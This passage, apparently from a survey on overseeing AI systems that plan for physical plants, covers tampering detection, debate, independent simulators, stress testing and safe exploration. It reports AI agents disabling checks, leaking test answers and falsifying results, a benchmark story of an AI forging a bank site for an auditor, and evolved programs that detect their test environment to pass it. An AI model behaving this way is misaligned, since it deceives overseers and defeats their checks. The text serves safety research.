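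### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned part of the problem into a test for real language models. Its four datasets contain cases with several measurements of one outcome. The measurements are always right in the *trusted* cases, but in the *untrusted* cases they are sometimes all positive even though the outcome didn't happen. The developers don't know which successes are fake, so a detector has to separate them from the real ones.

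The simplest dataset is the SmartVault written as short computer programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond, and the measurements check the contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In a fake success, the program removes the diamond, adds a rock of the same hardness and rewrites the other two checks. A second dataset contains stories in which an AI system with a profit target sometimes forges a bank website for the auditor. A third contains functions that pass their tests but are wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first, which passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The fourth, about properties of edited text, is more artificial.

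The best technique on most of the datasets relies on tampering that fools only some of the measurements. If one measurement is positive and another negative, something odd has probably happened. Roger and colleagues trained a detector to tell these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also recognise tampering that fooled every measurement. On the stories, the detector beat the simple methods but fell far short of a model trained on the true answers, which was nearly perfect. On the faulty functions, the simple methods did better. On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple methods, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the model trained on the true answers.

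A plant could use the same principle by measuring one thing in physically different ways, such as by temperature, pressure and the heat the jacket removes. A plan that distorted one measurement would then probably leave a mismatch with the others.

### What short-term measurements would catch

AI systems running a power plant might buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any, or they might hack the meters. Inexpensive measurements over a few days would expose both, if the overseer could be sure that nobody had tampered with the measurements. Many of the failures that matter most in running a plant are similarly concrete and short-term.

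The same measurements would miss a crack that takes ten years to grow through a turbine shaft, and they might miss harm outside the plant. One reply is that a system would need many actions to gain influence elsewhere, and that at least the early ones would have measurable effects nearby. But this assumes low stakes and fails if one or two actions are enough.

Measuring the consequences of an irreversible plan comes too late to prevent them. The overseer can instead have the system predict the measurements, then run the tampering detector on the prediction before the plan starts. Roger and colleagues' techniques allow this because they use a description of the actions and the predictor's internal state. The detector might still fail on the rare plans that would do the most damage.

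### Progress since 2023

Researchers have already observed tampering. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which AI agents disabled checks in their code, leaked the answers to tests or falsified intermediate results.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reported competitive results on the tampering benchmark without using any measurements from the untrusted cases. The method learns several rules that all fit the trusted cases but disagree on new ones. It would suit an untried physical plan, for which no measurements exist yet.

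Most other progress has been on related tasks. EleutherAI, a research group, trained "quirky" models that answered accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and used an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". A detector then used the model's internal state to classify which way it was answering. Its average AUROC was 0.95, meaning it ranked a random pair of cases correctly 95% of the time. But when Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors, none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that the approach might suit low-stakes uses but needs to improve before it is used when stakes are high. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.98 for language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

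Even a detector that scored 0.95 would be hard to use in a control room. Suppose 10 plans in 1,000 involve tampering, and the detector's scores for good and bad plans follow bell curves of equal width. To catch 95% of the bad plans, the detector would also flag about 25% of the good ones, giving the overseer about 245 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. At 0.98, there would still be about 100 false alarms.

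Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to avoid the human simulator by telling the model how reliable each judge is. They trained a small model to check one-digit sums, with rewards that encouraged it to agree with users' wrong answers. Each training example carried a label showing how easily its judge could be swayed. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, for a judge that can't be swayed. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. However, three of the nine training runs failed to learn the behaviour. The researchers could identify those runs because they knew the correct answers, but someone overseeing a novel reactor recipe would not know them.

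Other researchers try to read a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These models could recover facts the other model had learned in training, even when those facts didn't appear in its input.

These readings can also mislead. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer comes with no sign of how certain it is, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can make an oracle unable to detect particular concepts. A related method trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can contain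 enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what it does. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) supports their objection with experiments in which the descriptions contained more false or unsupported claims as the rebuilt activations became more accurate.

### Debate and critique

An overseer could also ask a second AI system to find fault with the plan. In *critique*, the second system lists flaws for a person to check. In *debate*, two systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. The debaters can narrow a dispute about a whole plan to one step, so the judge needs to check only that step. For example, if one system calls a recipe safe and the other replies that a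 quarter of the reagent will still be unreacted after 30 minutes, the judge can check just that figure.

The early results were encouraging but mixed. In 2018, a simple classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. The same year, Parrish and colleagues found that reading a single round of arguments didn't help people answer hard questions about a text.

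Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

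In the experiments with stories, the debaters could quote the text and the judges could see that the quotations were genuine, which may account for much of the benefit. When Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in 2024, debate clearly helped AI judges that lacked access to a text the debaters could read. The results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

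Debaters arguing about a physical forecast have no text to quote, but they can instead point to the record of an earlier batch or to a calculation based on conservation of energy. If the dispute is about a mixture that nobody has made, the judge may have no way to choose between two confident predictions. The most useful result of the debate might then be a small experiment whose outcome the two sides predict differently, such as measuring the heat from a few grams of the mixture.

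Christiano and colleagues argue that even ideal debate might not be enough. Training a network to predict how a protein folds may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain the folding to people. If so, a system's predictions could rely on information that no practical debate would convey.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Debate also can't reveal a harm that neither side foresees. Two copies of the same system share a world model and therefore its gaps. Even different AI agents may share errors, since those that Tu and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than with the laboratory results.

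The problem of eliciting latent knowledge covers only what the system knows. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the system understands the question and knows that its answer is wrong. Questions may reveal side effects that the system can predict, like those of Wentworth's fusion generator, but not hazards missing from its world model.

An overseer would benefit from knowing whether a system is hiding a hazard or is unaware of it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts a police technique that looks for signs that a suspect recognises a detail of the crime. The adapted method looks for a similar signal in a model's activations. The signal appeared in models trained to conceal what they knew, and disappeared when developers had removed the knowledge. An overseer might use such a test to check whether a system that denies a hazard recognises it. But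 somebody would first have to think of the hazard, and recognising a fact is simpler than predicting what a plan will do.

### Learning from a forecasting record

To find out how much a system foresees, the overseer has to compare its forecasts with events. One common measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

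A system's track record gives little evidence about rare harm unless it is long. If a system calls 300 plans safe and all 300 turn out safe, the overseer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the plans it calls safe are dangerous. If the harm takes ten years to appear, the overseer must wait a decade for even this much evidence.

The overseer can instead score forecasts for next week and use the scores to decide how far to trust forecasts for ten years ahead. This assumes that whatever will cause long-run errors already causes detectable short-run errors. Suppose two models predict how fast the wall of a steel tank corrodes. One predicts a loss of 0.1 mm a year indefinitely. The other predicts the same rate until a protective coating wears out after four years, and 1 mm a year after that. Their forecasts are identical for the first four years, but by year ten the first predicts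 a total loss of 1 mm and the second 6.4 mm. If the wall is 5 mm thick, only the second model predicts a leak by then.

Small errors can also grow. If a bacterial population's daily growth factor is 1% higher than a model assumes, the model's forecast will be about 5% too low after five days. If the growth could continue for a year, the true population would be about 38 times the forecast. Old plans whose long-term results are already known provide a better test, as long as the system hasn't seen those results in training.

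The overseer should also check whether the forecasts are about real outcomes or only instrument readings. A system can accurately predict a thermometer's readings even after a plan has made the thermometer useless. Its record is evidence about safety only if someone measures the real outcome independently.

### Early signs of late harm

Another approach is to predict a delayed outcome from early measurements, known as *surrogates*. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a way to combine several of them in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). Using past cases, an analyst first works out the average long-term outcome for each pattern of early measurements. This average is the surrogate index. A short trial then shows which early patterns a new treatment produces, and the estimated effect is

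average index with the new treatment − average index with the old one.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Using employment in the first year and a half, they could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years, and the standard error would have been 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full results.

Here is how it might work for pipes, with invented figures:

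| Crack after one year | Past pipes that leaked within 20 years | Share with old treatment | Share with new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2% | 60% | 90% |
| Deep | 30% | 40% | 10% |

The index predicts that 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2% of pipes will leak with the old treatment and 4.8% with the new one. The overseer has these estimates after one year instead of 20.

The key assumption is that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements. If the new treatment also makes the steel brittle, and crack depth after one year doesn't reflect this, the estimate will be too optimistic. The method also assumes that early cracks lead to leaks in the new pipes as often as they did in the old ones, and that the trial is a fair comparison, for example because the treatments were assigned at random.

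In the 1980s, doctors treated irregular heartbeats as a surrogate for the risk of death after a heart attack. Patients who had them were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a trial whose first results appeared in 1989, patients who took either of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo.

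An AI system that searches for plans with good early measurements makes this kind of failure more likely. Among thousands of possible treatments, some will reduce visible cracks without making the pipes any safer, and the search will favour them as much as the ones that work. An overseer can partly guard against this by leaving one early measurement out of the search and using it only to check the plan the search selects.

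## Testing the plan on independent models

The overseer can also run the plan on a simulator that the planner did not build. This requires a plan exact enough to simulate, but it doesn't rely on the planner's honesty.

For the reactor, engineers would first write a *specification*, an exact statement of what must never happen. It might require that the temperature never exceed 110°C, and that the vessel never hold enough unreacted reagent to heat the mixture past that limit if cooling failed. The simulator runs the recipe and predicts the temperature and the amount of unreacted reagent minute by minute. A program rejects the plan if the simulated reactor breaks a limit, and sends the plan to a person if the simulator's predictions differ from the planner's own by more than a few per cent.

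The second comparison can reveal a problem even when both predictions are within the limits. Suppose the planner predicts that 5% of the charge will be unreacted after 30 minutes, and the simulator predicts 20%. If cooling failed then, the mixture would reach 66°C by the first estimate and 84°C by the second. Neither temperature is dangerous, but at least one model is wrong about how fast the reaction starts.

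A *digital twin* is a simulation of a particular machine or plant that is updated with data from its sensors. If the stirrer wears down, a twin can adjust its estimate of the mixing, whereas an ordinary simulator still models the stirrer as new. But errors in the sensor data also carry over into the twin.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a learned component should report "unknown" when the assumptions behind it no longer hold. The same rule would suit a simulator. If nobody has measured the reaction above 80°C, the simulator should report "unknown" for a recipe that runs at 90°C instead of passing or failing it.

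### What independence requires

A simulator from another company isn't independent if it relies on the same measurements as the planner. If a laboratory underestimates the heat of the reaction, and both the planner and the simulator use that figure, both will classify an unsafe recipe as safe. Models trained on the same literature can also share errors, as the agents that Tu and colleagues tested may have done. The overseer therefore has to trace the source of each model's most important numbers and measure the critical ones separately.

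The planner also must not be able to test its plans on the overseer's simulator, even if the planner is not deceptive, because of how it chooses a plan.

### Why the best-scoring plan is overrated

A plan can get a high score because it is good or because the simulator is wrong in its favour. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan out of many selects for both good plans and simulator errors.

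Suppose a planner generates 1,000 candidate plans. Their true quality and the simulator's error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A plan's score is the sum of the two, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score, and the plan's true quality is only about 2.3.

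| Standard deviation of simulator error | Winner's average score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The least accurate simulator produces the best score but the worst plan, so an overseer who compared only the scores would choose that simulator.

Real simulators can be worse than this, because their errors don't always follow a bell curve. Suppose one plan in 1,000 triggers a software fault that adds ten points to its score. An engineer who tests a few dozen ordinary plans will probably miss the fault. A search over 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of including at least one that triggers it, and that plan will almost certainly get the highest score.

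### Plans that exploited faulty physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases of this from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures by repeatedly copying the best scorers with small random changes. When Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures, his simulator's motion calculations built up errors at high speed. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly, and the errors gave them extra energy that let them swim impossibly fast. In a later project, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, so they sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's corrections pushed them along.

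In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the computer could not store the value and it rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

Fixing the fault doesn't always end the problem. William Punch worked with physicists to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, and the next search broke a different physical law. They then gave up on the collaboration.

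These examples are the most striking of 90 submissions, so they don't show how often such exploits occur. They are also the easy ones to catch, because anyone can see that a creature shouldn't vibrate across the floor. A reactor recipe that scores well because the simulator overstates heat loss by 15% would look like a good recipe.

A controller might also behave differently in the simulator than in the plant. Charles Ofria wanted to keep digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed. Unnaturally clean sensor readings could similarly let a controller distinguish the simulator from the plant.

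### Using several models

The simplest protection is to keep one simulator out of the search and run only the winning plan on it. In the example with 1,000 candidates, a second simulator with independent errors would on average score the winner at its true quality, 2.3, and the overseer could see from the drop from 4.6 that the first simulator had overrated the plan. If the two simulators' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second would still overrate the plan by about 1.8.

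This protection weakens each time the planner revises and resubmits a plan. Suppose each version of a dangerous plan has an independent 5% chance of passing the second simulator by mistake. If the planner submits 20 versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The overseer should therefore count resubmissions and tell the planner as little as possible about why a plan failed.

Another approach is to score each plan on several models and count only the worst score. A fault that adds ten points in one of five models would raise a plan's average score by two points, but it can raise the worst score only if that model gave the lowest one. To gain much, the plan would have to exploit faults in all five models. But one overly pessimistic model can cause every useful plan to be rejected.

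### Searching for failures

A simulator predicts one outcome for one set of conditions, so the overseer also has to ask what happens if a valve sticks or a sensor drifts. Running the simulator under random conditions is a poor way to find rare failures. *Adaptive stress testing* instead trains a second AI system to cause them. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the aim as finding the most probable sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, … that ends in failure, in other words the one that maximises

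p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ).

At each step, the adversary chooses a disturbance x and receives log p(x) as its reward, so less likely disturbances earn lower rewards. Adding these rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At the end, the adversary receives a bonus if the system has failed, or otherwise a penalty equal to how far the system was from failing. The adversary can use this penalty to learn whether it is getting closer to causing a failure.

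A search for failures should account for their probability, because almost any system fails under bad enough conditions. Suppose the reactor overheats if a valve sticks, which happens in one batch in 10,000, or if the cooling and the stirrer both fail in the same batch. If those two failures are independent and each happens in one batch in 1,000, they coincide in one batch in a million, so the search should report the stuck valve.

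Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, software that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. They had only the compiled program and could not see its internal state, so their adversary controlled the simulator's random numbers. They also built a version that runs a new system alongside an existing one and looks for cases where only the new one fails. An overseer could use this to compare an AI system's recipe with the one the plant already uses. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies stress testing to ships.

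In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested commercial self-driving truck software. They simulated another vehicle cutting in front of the truck and added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. This establishes with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about 0.15%, so a truck that met 20 such manoeuvres a day could still crash about once a month.

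After 1,000 training runs, the adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs. It chose errors that were far less probable than typical random ones, so this figure isn't a crash rate. It also tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. A second method, which learns to generate a variety of dangerous errors, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but its errors were about as probable as those in the random runs. Braking could not have prevented four of the nine. Warner and colleagues blamed the other five on the planner, so its developers can work on fixing those failures.

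Failure search can't prove that a plan is safe, and it only explores disturbances that the simulator includes. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use similar methods, but that the number of things that can vary limits these methods. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports that failures found in simulators often don't occur in the real system. Its method uses a few real tests to correct the simulator's predictions and found up to twice as many real failures as the alternatives. For an irreversible plan, the real tests would have to be on something whose loss the overseer can accept, such as a small batch.

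### A bound on the probability of harm

Taking the worst score from several models requires deciding which models to include. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical answer in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They consider a set of theories that all fit the data, one of which is true. A majority vote could overrule the true theory, but the highest estimate of harm from the set can't be lower than the true theory's estimate.

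Their method starts with a list of theories and a prior probability for each, and updates the probabilities as data arrives. It ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is then

P(harm if the true theory holds) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any plausible theory.

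If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here is how it might work for a new recipe, with invented figures and α = 0.05:

| Theory | Probability after the data | Chance of harm | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction starts at once | 70% | 0.1% | Yes |
| Reaction starts slowly | 20% | 1% | Yes |
| An impurity can block the reaction | 8% | 20% | Yes |
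| The mixture decomposes at 80°C | 2% | 90% | No |

The chance of harm averages 3.7% across all four theories, but the bound is 20% because the third theory is plausible. An overseer who accepts up to a 5% chance of harm would approve the plan using the average but reject it using the bound.

The guarantee is weaker than α = 0.05 might suggest. If the four theories were equally probable at the start, the guarantee holds with a probability of just under 80%. Raising that probability to 99% requires an α below 0.0025, but then the fourth theory counts as plausible and the bound rises to 90%. With a million equally probable theories, α would have to be below one in 100 million, and almost any plan would have some plausible theory against it.

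The method doesn't require the data to be independent samples, which is useful in a plant whose conditions keep changing. But it assumes that someone has defined harm, that the probabilities are exact and that the true theory is on the list. If nobody has thought of the low-temperature decomposition, the bound doesn't cover it.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game in which some choices could cause an explosion. With a small α, it prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every choice. With α close to 1, it rejected few choices and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the bound in practice, even in a game where the true theory was among those considered. The paper also does not resolve how to stop an agent from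 finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk, the same problem that arises with the simulator.

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that only makes predictions. It estimates how much an action would raise the odds of harm, and a separate program blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Developers never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions, so training does not directly encourage it to steer events. This would make it a more independent checker than a copy of the planner.

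The new bound concerns the predictor itself:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, because hiding a serious harm would take many coordinated errors, but they haven't measured either for a real system.

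LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, and leaves open whether the training data contains enough information to recognise a given hazard. For an untested chemical mixture, the predictor may be more likely to fail in these ways. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, researchers were still building the system in November 2026.

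### When a learned model predicts safety wrongly

Developers increasingly learn world models from data instead of writing the physics by hand. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, use the term *predictive safety illusion* for a confident but wrong prediction that makes a dangerous action look approved. For example, Arriaga Santana and colleagues found video models in which dropped objects hung in the air. A robot that planned with one of these models would predict that it had plenty of time to catch a falling flask.

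The most useful statistic would be the share of plans a model passes as safe that turn out to be unsafe. Liu and colleagues found no public benchmark that measures this. Existing benchmarks measure how much harm a robot does or how accurate a model's predictions are, but don't link the two. A plant could calculate the figure if it logged every prediction, decision and outcome. It should do so for plans found by search, since a model that is right about ordinary plans may be wrong about those.

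Liu and colleagues also warn that people may trust generated videos of the future too much, although they cite no measurements of how much. The worry is reasonable because a video can look realistic while getting the one quantity that matters wrong. A supervisor watching a smooth animation of a reactor cannot see how much reagent is unreacted. A graph of that amount, showing the range of predictions from several models, would be more useful, though less persuasive.

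### Long forecasts and missing processes

Delay makes all of this harder. A simulator predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so errors carry forward. What happens to them depends on the physical system. Suppose a model of a tank's temperature adds an error of 0.1°C at every step:

| Steps ahead | Old errors shrink 10% a step | Old errors persist | Old errors grow 2% a step |
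|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7°C | 1.0°C | 1.1°C |
| 100 | 1.0°C | 10°C | 31°C |
| 300 | 1.0°C | 30°C | 1,900°C |

The first column describes a well-cooled tank, which returns to its set temperature after a disturbance. The third describes a tank whose reaction speeds up as it warms. After ten steps the three forecasts are almost equally good, but by step 300 the third is meaningless. A digital twin doesn't solve this, because new sensor readings correct its estimate of the present, but a forecast for ten years ahead still has to run without them.

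Late evidence also weakens the Bayesian method. The two corrosion models described earlier make the same predictions for the first four years, so readings from that period can't change their relative probabilities. If the pessimistic model is plausible at the start, the bound will keep blocking the plan, and the overseer will have no data to rule that model out.

The worst errors come from processes that the simulator leaves out. A model of a two-hour batch normally treats the vessel wall as fixed. Suppose an AI system finds a more acidic mixture that improves the yield but dissolves 0.002 mm of steel per batch. The simulator predicts each batch correctly, so the plan passes the test. At 1,000 batches a year, a 5 mm wall is gone in two and a half years. A fish farm model that ends at the net can't predict what escaped fish will do to the river.

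Independent models don't help if they all leave out the same processes. Five batch simulators that omit corrosion will agree with one another, and searching any of them for failures will never reveal a leak caused by corrosion. Searching for higher yield also doesn't steer a planner away from damage that its score leaves out. The overseer can partly compensate by listing everything that enters or leaves the modeled system, such as heat, dissolved metal and living organisms, and setting a limit on each. For example, measuring the iron in the reactor's waste after one batch would show, years before a leak, that the reactor wall was dissolving.

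## Exploring without entering states that cannot be left

A simulator can't reveal a process it leaves out, so someone eventually has to try the plan, or a cautious version of it, on the real plant. Many AI systems learn by trial and error, but usually in games or simulations, where mistakes do no harm.

### Why trial and error assumes that mistakes can be repaired

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try every kind of action and see what works. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this makes sense only if no mistake does too much harm. Some of these algorithms assume that no action has irreversible effects, and others assume that somebody returns the system to its starting point after each attempt. Either assumption can hold in a low-stakes setting, but both fail for a reactor that could explode,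 because nobody could undo the explosion.

When some actions are irreversible, an agent can't explore safely just by being careful. It also needs extra information, such as a starting point already known to be safe or a person to ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent's first choice is final, and without extra information it can't tell which action is which.

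### Being able to get back

An environment is *ergodic* if an agent can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, replaced this assumption with a requirement on the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions. Whenever somebody ends the experiment, the agent must have a way back to its home state that works with at least a chosen probability δ:

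P(the agent gets home from wherever it stopped) ≥ δ.

This probability takes into account both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings.

For example, suppose a rover moves between squares that share a side. It can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it.

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | Home, height 3 | Height 1 |
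| South | Height 2 | Unknown, 1 to 5 |

If the rover drops into the north-east square, it can't climb straight back. It has to go round through the unknown square, which it can enter only if the height there is 1 or 2. If all five heights are equally likely, the chance of getting home is 40%, so an overseer who requires 80% would forbid the move. But the rover can safely go south first, because it can climb back from height 2 to height 3. From the south square it can see the unknown square, and if the height there is 1 or 2, the north-east square becomes safe to visit.

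A rover that doesn't know which map is correct may choose the wrong way home even if every possible map contains a route, because the route may start to the left on one map and to the right on another. Checking exactly whether the rover can return despite this uncertainty can take impractically long, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check in seconds.

The method was tested in a simulation of a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees.

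| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned its return using a single average of the possible maps did just as badly, even with a 98% requirement.

A plant would need a much higher standard than 98%. If an overseer approved 50 independent experiments, each with a 2% chance of putting the plant in a state it could not leave, the chance of this happening at least once would be 64%.

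The overseer of a plant must also decide what counts as returning the reactor to a safe state. If the model of the reactor tracks only temperature, a vessel full of unreacted reagent looks the same as a safe one. If the model leaves out the steel wall, a batch that dissolves a little of the wall appears to return the reactor to its original state.

### Estimating what cannot be undone

An AI system can try to learn from recordings which changes are permanent. Plaut and colleagues describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) that uses the order of events. If one state always comes before another, as a whole glass comes before a broken one, the system infers that the change can't be reversed. The method offers no formal guarantee. If staff never drained a tank during the recordings, the system may wrongly conclude that filling it is irreversible. It also can't learn about damage that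 the recordings don't show, such as a thinning wall.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise irreversible changes instead of forbidding them, since some tasks require them. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

The function d measures how much the agent has disrupted its surroundings, and β sets how much that matters.

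The baseline for measuring an agent's side effects can create strange incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant may take a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may then put the vase back on the belt, where it will break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step.

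They also need a measure of disruption. Let R(x; s) be how easily the agent can reach state s from state x, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The simplest penalty is 1 − R(current; baseline), but it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all possible states s:

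d = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals g:

d = (1/number of goals) × Σ |V(baseline; g) − V(current; g)|.

Here, V is the most reward the agent could earn if it pursued goal g from that state. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it also penalises actions that make goals easier to achieve.

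Suppose a robot could permanently contaminate either or both of two clean tanks. Each tank can be clean or contaminated, so there are four possible states. The robot can reach all four at the start, two after contaminating one tank, and one after contaminating both. To measure attainable utility, suppose there are two goals, one for each tank, and each is worth 1 if its tank is clean and 0 otherwise.

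| | Simplest penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank contaminated | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both contaminated | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Both newer measures give the robot a reason to spare the second tank. In simple grid worlds, they avoided the bad incentives Krakovna and colleagues had identified, though the researchers don't claim to have found every such incentive.

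Delayed harm needs a further correction, because a vase that the agent has just put on a conveyor belt is still intact, even if it will later fall off and break. Krakovna and colleagues have the agent compare two predicted futures in which it does nothing more, one with its latest action and one without. They weight a state k steps ahead in proportion to γ^k, where γ is slightly less than 1, so permanent damage that begins after k steps counts γ^k times as much as immediate damage.

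If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a leak that begins in ten years counts less than a trillionth as much as one today. If γ is 0.9999, it counts 69% as much. Anyone who uses such a penalty for slow physical harm needs to choose γ to suit the delay, and the agent's model still has to predict the leak.

### Expanding outwards from a safe setting

An agent can rely on similar settings having similar results, rather than on being able to return to an earlier state. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea in an algorithm called SafeOpt, which looks for the best setting of a machine while keeping a measured quantity above a limit.

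SafeOpt uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that treats the unknown relationship as a random smooth curve. After each measurement, the model gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with at least one setting that people already know is safe.
2. Calculate a lower bound, μ − βσ, and an upper bound, μ + βσ, for each setting. A larger β makes the algorithm more cautious.
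3. Add a new setting to the safe set only if, for some setting already in the set, the lower bound − L × the distance between the two ≥ h. L is the most that the quantity can change per unit of distance.
4. Find the safe settings that could be the best or could help to expand the safe set, and test the most uncertain of them.
5. Update the model and repeat.

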